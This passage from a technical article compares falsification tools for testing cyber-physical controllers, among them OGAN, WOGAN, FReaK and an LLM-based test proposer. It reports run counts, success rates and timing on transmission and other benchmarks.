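OGAN was much faster on AT6, but its starting point near the middle of the ranges may have helped there too. ARIsTEO was much faster on AFC27, partly because OGAN spends its first 75 runs on random tests. The results don't show that a generator is generally better than direct search at finding a single failure.

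FReaK, a newer and stronger surrogate method, fits a model that is linear after a change of coordinates, so it can compute the least robust behavior with an exact solver instead of searching by trial and error. It was the best tool on 20 of the 21 requirements from the 2025 competition that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues examined, and it needed only 4.8 runs on average for AT1. Entrants could choose how to encode their inputs, so this average isn't directly comparable with OGAN's.

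A generator is therefore easier to justify when the tester wants many failures. Once trained, it can produce thousands of candidates with almost no further computation, while a direct search has to start again for each new test.

### Language models that propose tests

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replace the generator, the estimator and their training with a language model. Their program, LLM-Falsifier, sends the model a prompt with the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten tests with their robustness scores. The model returns one new test, which the program simulates and adds to the prompt with its score. This repeats until a test makes the system fail. The program simulates every proposed test because it has no filter to reject any beforehand.

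The prompt also includes some of the system's output and a "critical time", the moment that determined the robustness. For the transmission run that peaked at 119.6, the prompt gives the speed at 20 seconds as the source of the 0.419 robustness. WOGAN's analyzer would get only the test and its robustness.

To measure what this information adds, the researchers gave a small model, gpt-5-nano, four versions of the prompt. Given only numbers, it broke AT1 in nine of ten attempts, after an average of 25.2 runs. Given the requirement and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it succeeded every time, after an average of 1.4 runs. Adding the output values made more difference on the AT6 requirement with a limit of 35, cutting the average from 33.9 runs to 15.3. Adding the critical time reduced it to 9.7.

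In the main experiment, the stronger gpt-5-mini ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties, although it had only 100 runs per attempt and the competition tools had up to 1,500. It broke six requirements on the first run in every attempt, which no method that starts from random tests can do reliably. It also broke CC4 in five of ten attempts, while OGAN and WOGAN's finished generators never did.

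The language model did badly when the names gave it little to reason about. For one of the neural magnet controller's requirements, it found a failing test in only one of ten attempts, while uniformly random testing succeeded every time, after 38.6 runs on average. It also failed on two requirements about gear changes, where the score takes only a few values. WOGAN could stall on coarse scores too, so replacing its learned models with a language model doesn't remove that weakness.

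Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't compare their program with OGAN or WOGAN, and they also use different inputs. A transmission test consists of seven throttle values and three brake values with smooth curves between them, instead of six constant steps for each. Each attempt ends at the first failure, so the results don't measure variety.

The program needs fewer runs but takes longer on each proposal. With gpt-5-mini, one round took about 82 seconds on the transmission benchmark, whose simulation takes less than a second. On the AT6 requirement with a limit of 35, the program needed 3.3 runs on average, or about four and a half minutes. OGAN needed 88 runs but took only a little over two minutes, on a different machine. If each simulation took 30 seconds, the program would need about six minutes and OGAN about 44.
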